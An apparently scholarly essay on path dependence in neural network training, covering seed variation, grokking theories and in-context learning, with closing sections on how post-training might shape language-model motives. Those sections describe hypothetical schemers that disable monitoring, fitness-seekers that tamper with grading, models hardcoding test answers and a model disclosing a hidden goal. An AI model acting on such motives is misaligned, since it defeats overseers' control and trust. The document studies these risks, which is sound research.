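Nobody can explain away an alternative like this if it gives different answers. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the text classifiers that Saphra later discussed, which did tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. For each pair of trained networks, the researchers moved the weights along a straight line from one set to the other and measured the loss on the way. The loss stayed low between networks in the same cluster but rose and fell again between networks in different clusters, as if they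 were in separate valleys.

These clusters handled unfamiliar text differently even though the training procedure was the same, so ordinary training could lead to either way of handling it. The rise in the loss when their weights are mixed doesn't prove on its own that the networks do different things, because the loss would also rise if two networks had the same neurons in a different order.

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) shows a clear case of path dependence. The researchers took networks already trained on images and text and trained them further to judge whether objects were the same or different. Every run of a given network started with identical weights and differed only in the order and grouping of the training examples. In two of the setups, most of the five runs did well on three sets of unfamiliar images, but one run in one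 setup and two in the other did much worse on all three. The order and grouping of the examples seem to have determined whether a network found the general solution.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed a task with two known solutions. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could succeed by counting, which accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, or by checking nesting, which also requires that no bracket closes before it opens. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "())", and they gave the same label to every training string. Only counting accepts "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested.

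All the networks classified familiar kinds of string with at least 99% accuracy. On strings where counting and checking nesting give different answers, most networks followed one rule or the other, with few in between. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and other settings. Weight decay made the nesting rule more common in two-layer networks, but the counting rule more common in those with one or three layers. Anyone who says that weight decay favours the simpler rule therefore has to explain why the simpler rule changes with the number of layers.

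A third group of networks followed a rule that the researchers hadn't intended to offer, accepting an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the incorrect ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from earlier in training, and that the networks had learned to override it only on strings like those in training. Checkpoints support this, since some one-layer networks that ended up counting had passed through a similar stage. The rule persisted only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay.

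The networks also differed internally. Some had attention heads that marked where a string broke the nesting rule, and these networks usually checked nesting on unfamiliar strings. But disabling some kinds of these heads made the networks rely more on the nesting rule, so those heads were correlated with the rule but did not produce it.

Even three seeds can be enough to show that a single training run is unreliable. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) studied how networks handle conflicting information in their context, in 25 training settings with three seeds each. In eight of the settings, even the direction of the network's preference varied between seeds. Rerunning a seed gave exactly the same result, so the variation came from the seeds and not from computational faults. The paper therefore does not attribute a mechanism to any single setting.

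### Forcing a network to find another way

Sometimes training reaches the same solution from every seed. The task may have only one solution, or training may never find the others. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to find out which by penalising the usual solution.

A recurrent network processes its input over time, and its activity at each moment affects its activity at the next. In one of their tasks, a memory task, the network received an angle, had to remember it during a delay, and then report it. For each task they first trained 40 networks in the ordinary way, using ten seeds at each of four scales for the initial weights. In the memory task, all 40 developed a ring of nearly stable states, one for each angle. While a network was remembering an angle, its activity stayed at the corresponding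 point on the ring.

The researchers then trained a new network with a different loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × similarity to the first network

The researchers measured similarity by how well a linear formula could predict the first network's activity from the new network's. If they had predicted in the other direction, the new network could have seemed different while keeping the old solution, just by adding irrelevant activity that the first network's activity couldn't predict. They also left out the part of the activity that directly produces the output, since any two networks that do the task must share it.

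The new network had no ring. Its activity kept rotating during the delay, and the direction that represented the angle rotated with it. The network did worse than the ordinary networks when the delay was short, but clearly better on the hardest trials, which had long delays and a lot of noise. If it had used the usual solution in a different form, it would probably not have done better on some trials and worse on others. A third network, trained with a penalty for resembling either of the first two, never did better than the ordinary ones and may simply have learned the task less well.

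So another solution exists, and gradient descent can find it with a suitable penalty. This doesn't show that ordinary training could have found it. One could test whether the solution would at least survive ordinary training by removing the penalty, training for longer and checking whether the ring came back. Chen and colleagues did something similar with BERT, suppressing syntactic attention early in training and then stopping. If they suppressed it for long enough, it never made its usual jump. That is better evidence of a real alternative, because the network kept its other strategy under the ordinary loss.

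The experiment also shows why agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a task has only one solution. The 40 networks used the ring because of their inductive bias, not because the task required it, so their agreement doesn't show that brains must use the ring too. Qian and Pehlevan mention signs of rotating activity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

Researchers can change that bias without penalising any particular solution. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output. The most common rule passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, and it encourages networks to learn simple functions. When Teney and colleagues replaced it with rules they had optimised for particular tasks, some image networks relied on different features of the pictures.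 The features a network ignores under the usual rule may therefore be ones it could easily have used under another.

The initial weights matter as well. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared four architectures on tasks such as learning a concept from five examples. With random initial weights, average accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the architecture and data format. With initial weights adapted to similar tasks, the range narrowed to between 82% and 86%. A difference that people attribute to architecture may therefore depend partly on the initial weights. But this experiment compared accuracy, and equally accurate networks can have different solutions.

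### Language models that grow alike

The best evidence that alternatives sometimes don't matter comes from language models. The PolyPythia collection has models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer et al., 2025) uses five of the seeds and compares, at many checkpoints, the next-word probabilities of models of the same size.

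According to Trott, other researchers found four phases in training. At first the models had learned almost nothing and were all alike. Then their predictions converged rapidly, diverged, and slowly converged again. The last phase was clearest in the larger models, while the smaller ones converged less, or more slowly. Trott found much the same pattern in whether models prefer "I gave him the ball" or "I gave the ball to him".

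Trott speculates that the models first converge because they all learn which words and short phrases are common. This fits another result he describes. Small language models' predictions most closely matched simple word frequencies after about 1,000 steps, and then matched the frequencies of longer and longer phrases. He also speculates that the models might diverge because they generalise in different ways, and that the larger ones might converge again because they arrive at the same account of the language.

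He also says that the seeds were trained on the same text in the same order, but *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced the collection, mentions different data orders. Convergence is more impressive if the order varied. *PolyPythias* found training to be largely stable across seeds "with some exceptions".

Convergence has also appeared in language models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits in models of different sizes and at different checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues summarise the result as consistency in the high-level mechanisms. But models of different sizes from one family share a lot, including their training text, so this doesn't show what other text or another architecture would have produced.

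These results favour explaining the ordinary predictions of larger models by training pressure rather than by the path of one run. Path dependence therefore varies with model size, the stage of training and the feature we want to explain. A researcher who compared seeds only while the runs were diverging would overestimate how much the seed matters by the end of training.

Networks that agree on ordinary text may still have learned different solutions that diverge only on rare or unfamiliar inputs, as Li and colleagues' networks did.

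### How many runs are enough

If an alternative appears in none of n independent training runs, the fraction of runs that lead to it is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If that fraction is r, the chance that none of the n runs leads to the alternative is (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals 5% when r is close to 3/n.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) used 50 seeds to study how models learn rules of grammar, which gives a limit of about 6%. To show that an alternative occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, we would need about 300 runs without it. The rule gives too high a limit when there are very few runs. For the five runs of the adding network, it gives 60% rather than the 45% we calculated earlier.

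The runs must also be independent. Li and colleagues made 15 runs for each combination of settings by pairing five sets of initial weights with three data orders. If the initial weights largely determine the rule, the 15 runs provide little more evidence than five would. The limit also applies only to the procedure that produced the runs. For example, 40 runs, with ten at each of four scales of initial weights, give a limit of about 7% for the mixture of scales but about 26% for any single scale.

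Researchers must also be able to recognise the alternative. Before anyone had described the Pizza, a thousand runs could have contained hundreds of Pizzas without anyone noticing. We can use the rule to bound how often a known alternative occurs, but not to estimate how many alternatives nobody has thought of.

Some alternatives are real but rare. McCracken and colleagues report that a network can learn to add with a single frequency, but that this seldom happens and only at extreme training settings. With one frequency, the best wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. Their formula implies that, with a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer will beat every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. This is consistent with the two runs of the adding network described earlier, which used four and five frequencies. The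 need for a clear margin may explain why a network uses several frequencies rather than one, but it doesn't explain which ones.

The table applies these standards to the main contrasts. The percentages treat the runs as independent.

| Contrast | Evidence | Was the alternative real? |
|---|---|---|
| One way of handling unfamiliar text rather than another, in text classifiers | Different runs of the same procedure led to each | Yes |
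| Nesting rather than counting, with two or three layers | Ordinary training led to both rules | Yes, though how often depends on the settings |
| Counting rather than judging by the first bracket, with one layer and weight decay | None of 60 runs used the first bracket, but some runs without weight decay did | Yes, but weight decay keeps it below about 5% |
| Counting rather than nesting, with one layer | None of 90 runs learned nesting | Unknown, and below about 3% if it can happen at all |
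| A stable ring rather than rotating memory | None of 40 ordinary runs had rotating memory, but a penalised run did | It exists, but ordinary training leads to it in fewer than about 7% of runs, if ever |
| The Clock rather than the Pizza | Zhong and colleagues found both, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider them the same | Disputed |

Weight decay is a good explanation of why a one-layer bracket network counts instead of judging by the first bracket, because some networks trained without it judge by the first bracket. It doesn't explain why the network counts instead of checking nesting, since one-layer networks trained without weight decay never learned to check nesting either. One layer may be too few to learn that rule. If so, the architecture explains why the networks didn't learn it, and an account of what training favoured would add nothing.

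## Whether explanations by training pressure make new predictions

We could tell what weight decay explains about the bracket networks only because someone had already trained them with and without it. We can trust an explanation more if it correctly predicts the results of training runs that nobody has tried. Biderman and colleagues give an example from biology. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that something had to pollinate the flower, and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Someone found the moth more than forty years later.

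Explanations of grokking have led to predictions of this kind. The adding network grokked, meaning that it memorised its training pairs long before it could solve pairs it hadn't been trained on. Researchers disagree about what happens during the delay and why it ends.

### How weight decay could favour a general method

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a network that multiplies each of its three inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Its single training example has the inputs 1, 1 and 1 and the answer 3. The weights 3, 0 and 0 fit this example perfectly, but they turn 2, 5 and 4 into 6 instead of 11. The weights 1, 1 and 1 add any three numbers correctly.

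Without weight decay, a network that reached the weights 3, 0 and 0 would stay there, because its loss would be zero. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 9 for those weights and 3 for 1, 1 and 1. A network trained with weight decay therefore fits its example quickly and then drifts towards 1, 1 and 1, the weights that add its inputs.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that something similar happens in larger networks. They think weight decay favours a general circuit over one that memorises because the general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally strong scores from smaller weights. The usual measure of the weights' total size is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

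Efficiency matters because a network can keep lowering its loss after it gets every training example right. Suppose there are two possible answers. If the right one scores 2 and the wrong one scores 0, the loss is about 0.13. If the right one scores 4 instead, the loss is about 0.02. Larger weights give stronger scores, but weight decay penalizes larger weights. Training therefore strengthens whichever circuit produces strong scores with the smallest weights.

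If the memorising circuit forms first but the general one is more efficient, training will gradually weaken the memorising circuit and strengthen the general one. The network answers the training examples correctly throughout this shift, and eventually it answers unseen examples correctly too.

Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation. They supplied two lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training examples, and used gradient descent to set how strongly each was weighted. Grokking occurred when the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. When it was less efficient, the test results never improved, and when both tables strengthened equally fast, the test results improved without delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough for grokking, but not that real networks meet them, because the researchers built the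 conditions in.

### Why memorising gets more expensive

A memorising circuit has to store something for nearly every new training example, so the weights it needs should grow with the training set. The weights needed for a general method should not grow, because the method already handles the new examples.

Some invented numbers make the consequences easier to see. Suppose that, to reach scores of a certain strength, memorising costs 0.01 for each training example and the general method costs a flat 20. With D examples, the two penalties are

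memorising: λ × 0.01 × D

general method: λ × 20

where λ is now the strength of weight decay. They are equal when D is 2,000, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. With 1,000 examples, memorising costs only 10 and is the cheaper method. With the adding network's 3,830 or so, it costs about 38 and the general method is cheaper.

Doubling λ doubles both penalties, so they are still equal at 2,000 examples. Stronger weight decay might make the change happen sooner, but it shouldn't alter which circuit the network ends up using. If λ is zero, both penalties vanish and the calculation doesn't favor either circuit.

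### Four predictions and their tests

Varma and colleagues first tested their prediction that efficiency depends on the size of the training set. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these networks could only memorise. To get networks that used the general method, they chose large training sets and checked that over 95% of the strength of the scores came from the rotations. With more examples, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce equally strong scores, but the general ones didn't.

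The measurements varied a great deal between seeds, and at the extremes memorising was more efficient. Still, they give some reason to treat efficiency as a real property of circuits, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that it is non-ontic.

The most surprising prediction was that a network could lose a general method it had already learned. In the invented example, cutting the training set to 500 examples would reduce the cost of memorising to 5, so a network that had been adding correctly should go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 addition pairs, then continued training on only a small subset. If the subset was small enough, the networks still got every training pair right but nearly all the others wrong.

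Networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one, but here the researchers had only removed examples, and the networks had already known the right answer to every pair that remained. As predicted, test results changed sharply from good to bad as the subset got smaller. In line with the third prediction, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the subset size at which this happened. The researchers also found ungrokking in other tasks, and in most of them the transition again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

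The fourth prediction was that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might generalise only in part, which they call semi-grokking. They tried 20 training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, with ten seeds each. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended this way, and one levelled off at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before reaching full accuracy. This prediction was less risky than ungrokking, because the theory also allowed one circuit to dominate in every run, so the absence of semi-grokking would not have refuted it.

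This account is one of the best explanations by training pressure, but one result fits it less well. A network starting from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, but networks that had already learned to add fell to about 70% only when their training sets shrank to between 800 and 1,000 pairs. If the outcome depended only on which circuit was more efficient, the threshold would be about the same in both cases. Varma and colleagues concede that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

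A network can also lose a general method for other reasons. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that grokked without weight decay and then, much later, stopped generalising. With a small amount of weight decay, its test accuracy stayed stable. A drop in test accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence for the efficiency account. The stronger evidence is that ungrokking depends on the size of the training set and hardly at all on the strength of weight decay.

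### Grokking without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a network to add modulo 23 using 90% of the pairs and no weight decay. The network's weight norm increased as it grokked. They attribute grokking to a delay in learning useful features.

If a network's weights stay close to their starting values, its output changes almost in proportion to how far they move:

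output ≈ initial output + initial slope × change in weights

Researchers call this lazy training. The network can only recombine the features that its random initial weights provide. These may be enough to fit the training examples but useless for new ones. On this account, grokking occurs when the network first fits the training data with these initial features and only later learns better ones.

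Multiplying a network's output by a large number makes the network lazier. If the multiplier is 100, the weights have to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same change in output, so the features hardly change. Kumar and colleagues could lengthen or remove the delay by varying the multiplier, even in the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

They think weight decay helps because it keeps changing the weights and so pushes a network out of lazy training. If so, making a network lazier should cancel the effect of stronger weight decay. When they raised the weight decay from 1 to 5, the delay disappeared. It came back when they then made the network lazier by raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 1.4.

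In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) investigated why networks so often fail to grok without weight decay. They traced the failure to the computer's arithmetic. A network normally turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose there are 113 possible answers, and the right one scores 25 higher than each of the others. The other 112 terms then add up to less than two billionths of the right answer's term. Standard arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds the right answer's probability to exactly 1 and the loss to exactly 0.

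Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. Training on the example no longer raises the score of its right answer, and they found that this was enough to stop a network from generalising. The collapse happens because, once a network has fitted the training data, most of each update only scales up its scores, which lowers the loss without changing any answer.

The researchers tested this account by changing the arithmetic precision, the softmax and the optimiser. The more precise the arithmetic, the further networks generalised before they got stuck. A network trained on 40% of the addition pairs without weight decay stayed at chance on new pairs when it used the ordinary softmax. When the researchers replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, the network grokked while its weight norm rose. They also designed an optimiser that discards the part of each update that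 would only scale the weights, and networks trained with it generalised without the long delay.

### What success without weight decay refutes

These experiments refute the claim that grokking requires weight decay or a falling weight norm. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it. Varma and colleagues knew in 2023 that networks can grok without weight decay, and called this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggested that gradient descent may itself tend towards efficient circuits, and that weight decay strengthens this tendency. Grokking would then take longer with less weight decay but might still happen with none.

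This has some independent support, though it could still be an excuse to save the theory. Prieto and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that, in certain networks, gradient descent keeps widening the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, relative to the size of the weights, even after the network gets every training answer right. That is close to increasing efficiency. Softmax Collapse would stop this process early, so efficiency and numerical failure could be parts of the same explanation. One could test this by taking a network that had grokked without weight decay, with the numerical failure fixed, and training it on fewer pairs. If it ungrokked, that would be good evidence that efficiency matters even without weight decay.

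A more serious objection is that in two of Kumar and colleagues' tasks, the general solution had larger weights than the memorising solution the network started with. This is evidence against efficiency in those networks, but it is not conclusive. Efficiency is a comparison between circuits that give equally strong scores, and lazy training may have fitted the data only imperfectly.

The rival accounts have limits too. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that grokking can occur in linear regression with weight decay. A linear model has fixed features, so its delay in generalizing can't come from learning better ones. Kumar and colleagues also found that the transformer left the lazy training regime quite early, yet still grokked. They conclude that the move from lazy training to feature learning is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

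| Observation | What it tells us about the accounts |
|---|---|
| Networks lose a general method when their training set shrinks | Efficiency predicts this, and neither rival gives an obvious reason for it |
| Changing only the multiplier on the output removes the delay | Late feature learning predicts this. Efficiency says which circuit wins but not how fast each one forms |
| Networks grok without weight decay while their norm rises | Weight decay can't be the only source of the pressure |
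| Linear regression can grok | Feature learning isn't necessary |
| More precise arithmetic lets networks generalise further | Only the numerical account predicts this |

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the norm's role more directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. When they let small networks train freely on modular addition, the norm at the moment of grokking varied by only 1–2% across training sets of different sizes, which made it look like a threshold. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The networks grokked at every value chosen, but the wait before grokking grew exponentially with the norm. According to their formula, raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value roughly doubles the wait (a factor of e^0.75, or about 2.1).

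This result rules out explanations that require a particular weight norm, but not explanations based on efficiency, because a network can still lower its loss by using a fixed total weight size more efficiently. The results also depend on the architecture, since normalisation layers, which are common, weaken the link between the weight norm and the network's outputs.

We also have to revise the earlier explanation of the adding network. The comparison with unregularised networks still shows that regularisation matters, but not what weight decay did. Weight decay may have penalised the rotations less than stored answers, prevented the arithmetic from failing, pushed the network out of lazy training, or done some combination of these. So a claim about what a network would have learned under different training can be true even if the training pressure used to explain it is wrong.

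The dispute was still open in 2026. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) says that nobody has proposed a unified explanation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that similar learning curves can have different causes. A unified explanation may therefore not exist, in which case each account might be right about some networks.

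### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn from their prompts, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations and then another English word will often translate the new word, although its weights haven't changed. Researchers trying to explain how this ability arises in training have encountered more unexpected results than those explaining grokking.

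*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) attributed much of in-context learning to a kind of attention head called an induction head. Suppose "Ms Okafor" appears in a passage and "Ms" appears again later. An earlier head has marked each word with the word before it. The induction head finds the word marked "Ms", which is "Okafor", and makes it more likely as the next word.

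Induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. One-layer models showed neither change, since induction needs two heads in sequence. Olsson and colleagues predicted that one-layer models would also improve abruptly if the architecture were altered to let a single layer do both steps, and the altered models did. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

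In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh and colleagues studied why the change is so sudden. They trained small transformers to label images from examples in the prompt, holding parts of the network's activity fixed throughout training. By fixing different parts, they identified three subcircuits that had to work together.

A calculation shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose three parts have strengths a, b and c, and the output depends on a × b × c. If each is 0.1, a small increase in a raises the product by 0.01 times as much. If each is 0.5, the same increase has 25 times the effect. Each part therefore improves slowly until the others have improved, and then they all improve quickly. If the researchers supplied b and c at full strength, a would not be slowed in this way. Inspecting the finished network could reveal the three parts, but not which of them had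 slowed the others.

The ability can also fade. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels they could either read from the prompt or memorise. The networks first learned to use the prompt, then gradually stopped relying on it, even as their training loss kept falling. Weight decay helped preserve the ability. Varma and colleagues suggested that efficiency explains this too, because using the prompt is a general method and weight decay should favour it when there is enough data. If they are right, weight decay should fail to preserve the ability when there is too little data, which can be tested.

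However, Singh and colleagues found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) that in-context learning gave way to a hybrid strategy rather than plain memorisation. The networks had memorised which label went with which image, but could use this knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Explaining the fading as competition between in-context learning and pure memorisation therefore misdescribes the second strategy.

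The hybrid also shared parts with in-context learning, the strategy it replaced. In Singh and colleagues' networks, in-context learning emerged quickly only because the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. They built a small mathematical model of these interactions and used it to find a training set-up in which in-context learning appeared and lasted. This is an example of what Biderman and colleagues call design, though only in a small network.

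Yin and Steinhardt corrected another part of this account in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They compared induction heads in 12 language models with function vector heads, whose activity represents the task that examples in the prompt demonstrate, such as translating into French. When they disabled each kind, learning from a few examples turned out to depend mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Copying a name from earlier in a passage and working out a task from examples are different abilities, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

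Many of the function vector heads had started as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes it easier to learn the more complex function vector mechanism. To test this, researchers could suppress induction early in training, as Chen and colleagues did with syntactic attention, and see whether function vector heads still form.

### What made the explanations testable

Varma and colleagues' prediction of ungrokking could have failed because they defined efficiency without referring to grokking. They could measure it in networks that only memorised and use the result to predict what other networks would do. If they had instead defined the efficient circuit as the one the network ended up using, no experiment could have proved them wrong. The other successful tests also involved something researchers could change directly, such as the number of examples, the output multiplier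 or the precision of the arithmetic.

A prediction that something will never happen needs a time limit. Some of Truong and colleagues' networks seemed unable to generalise at high norms under a fixed training budget, but the delay formula implied that they needed longer. A prediction that grokking will happen eventually also needs a time limit, because otherwise its defenders can always ask for more training.

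Exact predictions are easier to prove wrong, and their errors can be measured. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used measured learning speeds to predict the boundary of the region where grokking occurs. The predicted limit for p, the size of the arithmetic task, was about 168. This was somewhat too low, as five cases of grokking occurred above it, at 173, 181 and 191.

A single training run rarely provides a fair test of a prediction. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with fewer than 12,000 weights on modular arithmetic, using many seeds. Changing the number of processor threads, which only alters the order in which numbers are added, changed whether the network grokked for 49 of 300 seeds, but the overall proportion that grokked did not detectably change. Three striking effects that Ootani first saw in single runs, including one in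 which the number of threads seemed to control grokking, disappeared with more seeds.

The same study shows why researchers need to specify what they are predicting. As Ootani increased weight decay, the proportion of seeds that grokked rose from 20% to 90%, then fell to zero when the decay became too strong. Varma and colleagues claim that the strength of weight decay doesn't change the critical dataset size. Ootani's result doesn't contradict this, because the claim concerns which circuit dominates after enough training, while Ootani counted how many networks generalised within a limited number of passes. Refuting the claim would require training networks to convergence and finding that the critical size changed with weight decay.

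## Explaining large language models that cannot be retrained

Ootani could train a small transformer hundreds of times to see whether a striking result would recur. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial language model, because they have neither its training data nor enough computers, and even the company that made it rarely repeats such an expensive run. People still explain these models by their training. Some reason about what the training would have favoured. Others take a finished model, train it a little further in two slightly different ways and compare the results. After an accident, the developer can also review the training records.

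A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers use example conversations and reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant. Two general accounts of assistants' behaviour emphasise different stages.

### How reward could select a motive

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model of post-training. It describes a language model in terms of cognitive patterns, which are internal computations that influence its actions, such as considering what the user wants or what the grader will check. When a pattern leads to actions that earn a high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens it, so it has more influence over the finished language model.

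Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts at a task and just tries to do the task in the rest. Attempts that consider the grader get an average reward of 0.9, and the others get 0.6. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The odds of thinking about the grader start at 1 to 99 and grow by half each round, so after 12 rounds the model thinks about the grader in more than half its attempts. But if the model improved at the task until its other attempts also averaged 0.9, that share would stop growing.

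Mallen and Shlegeris represent the possible consequences of a pattern's actions as a causal graph. For a coding task, part of it might look like this:

the code passes its tests → high reward → the pattern gains influence in the released model → long-term power

A pattern can aim at any point along this chain. A "kludge" aims at things that come before the reward, such as passing tests or pleasing the user. A "fitness-seeker" aims at the reward itself, or at the influence that follows from it. A "schemer" aims at something further along, such as power to pursue a long-term goal, and seeks influence only as a means to that.

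All of these motives lead to code that passes the tests, and to cheating if cheating works, so training rewards them equally. After release, they lead to different behaviour. A kludge might keep hardcoding the answers to tests, a fitness-seeker might find a new way to interfere with the grading, and a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it. As with an equilibrium explanation, we can predict the behaviour that training produces without following every step, but we can't infer the motive from that behaviour.

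Other factors may favour one motive over another. A model may start out with one of them more often, or get better at acting on it more quickly. A habit that helps with many tasks also has an advantage over a trick that helps with only one, because each of those tasks can strengthen it. Researchers would have to measure these factors before they could use the model to predict the motive.

The model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, which the paper says might be the most important cause of all. It also leaves out many of the specific ways a motive could first arise. The paper notes that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than natural selection, and predicts the same for AI systems once they are coherent enough to influence one another over long periods. It still describes the model as useful for the near future. But because the model omits so much,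 it is better at listing possible motives than at explaining why a particular AI has the ones it does.

### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, starts from pretraining instead. To predict novels, interviews and arguments on web forums, a model has to predict what different people would say, so it learns to imitate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. On this account, we can understand most of what an AI assistant does by asking what that character would do.

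The account also predicts how training will generalise. For each training example, we ask what sort of character would give that answer, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. The strictest form of this is Bayesian updating. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being an honest programmer and 1% to it being a malicious one. An honest programmer puts a security flaw in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. Training on one flawed program raises the probability of malice to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. But if the user had asked for flawed code, both programmers would have supplied it, so the probability would stay at 1%. Marks and colleagues think the strict form is somewhat too strong.

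Some of their evidence comes from odd behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Wang and colleagues also found internal evidence, a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening it made misaligned behaviour more or less common.

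Other behaviour does not much resemble that of any character. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was, answered "No" and then contradicted itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying model was trying to portray a coherent Assistant and failing, as an author might write a character badly. This may be right, but almost any counterexample could be explained away like this unless the account's defenders say beforehand which mistakes they would attribute to a lack of ability. Marks and colleagues also warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the internal evidence look more favourable to the account than it is.

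### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts could be partly right, if pretraining supplies the candidates and training selects among them by reward. The accounts differ on traits that earn no reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and seems to reason worse when it does. This is unsurprising if the Assistant is based on human characters. Selection by reward gives no reason to expect it, though a defender of that account could say that the pressure against panic has been too weak to remove it.

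They also disagree about what more reinforcement learning will do. If reward is what matters, more training should tie motives more closely to it, whether or not those motives resemble anything human. People who expect this cite how often models exploit faulty tests, and training runs in which models began to reason explicitly about reward. Marks and colleagues expect training to keep reusing human-like characters as long as that is an easy way to do well. They accept that much more post-training could create goals that belong to no character, and that their account may then become less useful. They didn't notice this happening in 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they were relying on impression rather than measurement.

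One of their own examples shows how reward could create such a goal. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user loses interest, until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it. Someone who examined only the characters, or assumed that whatever training rewards must be a motive of the Assistant, would miss this.

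### Counting possible schemers

Neither account covers how likely training is to produce a schemer. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith, who studies AI risk, gave an argument that it might be quite likely. A model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward without scheming, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it gain the power to pursue that goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

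In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems is 19,999 to the power of about 100 million. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the remaining problems, yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

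Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. The experiment added a term to the loss that rewarded such failure. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5%. The bad solutions were often close to the good one, but ordinary training avoided them.

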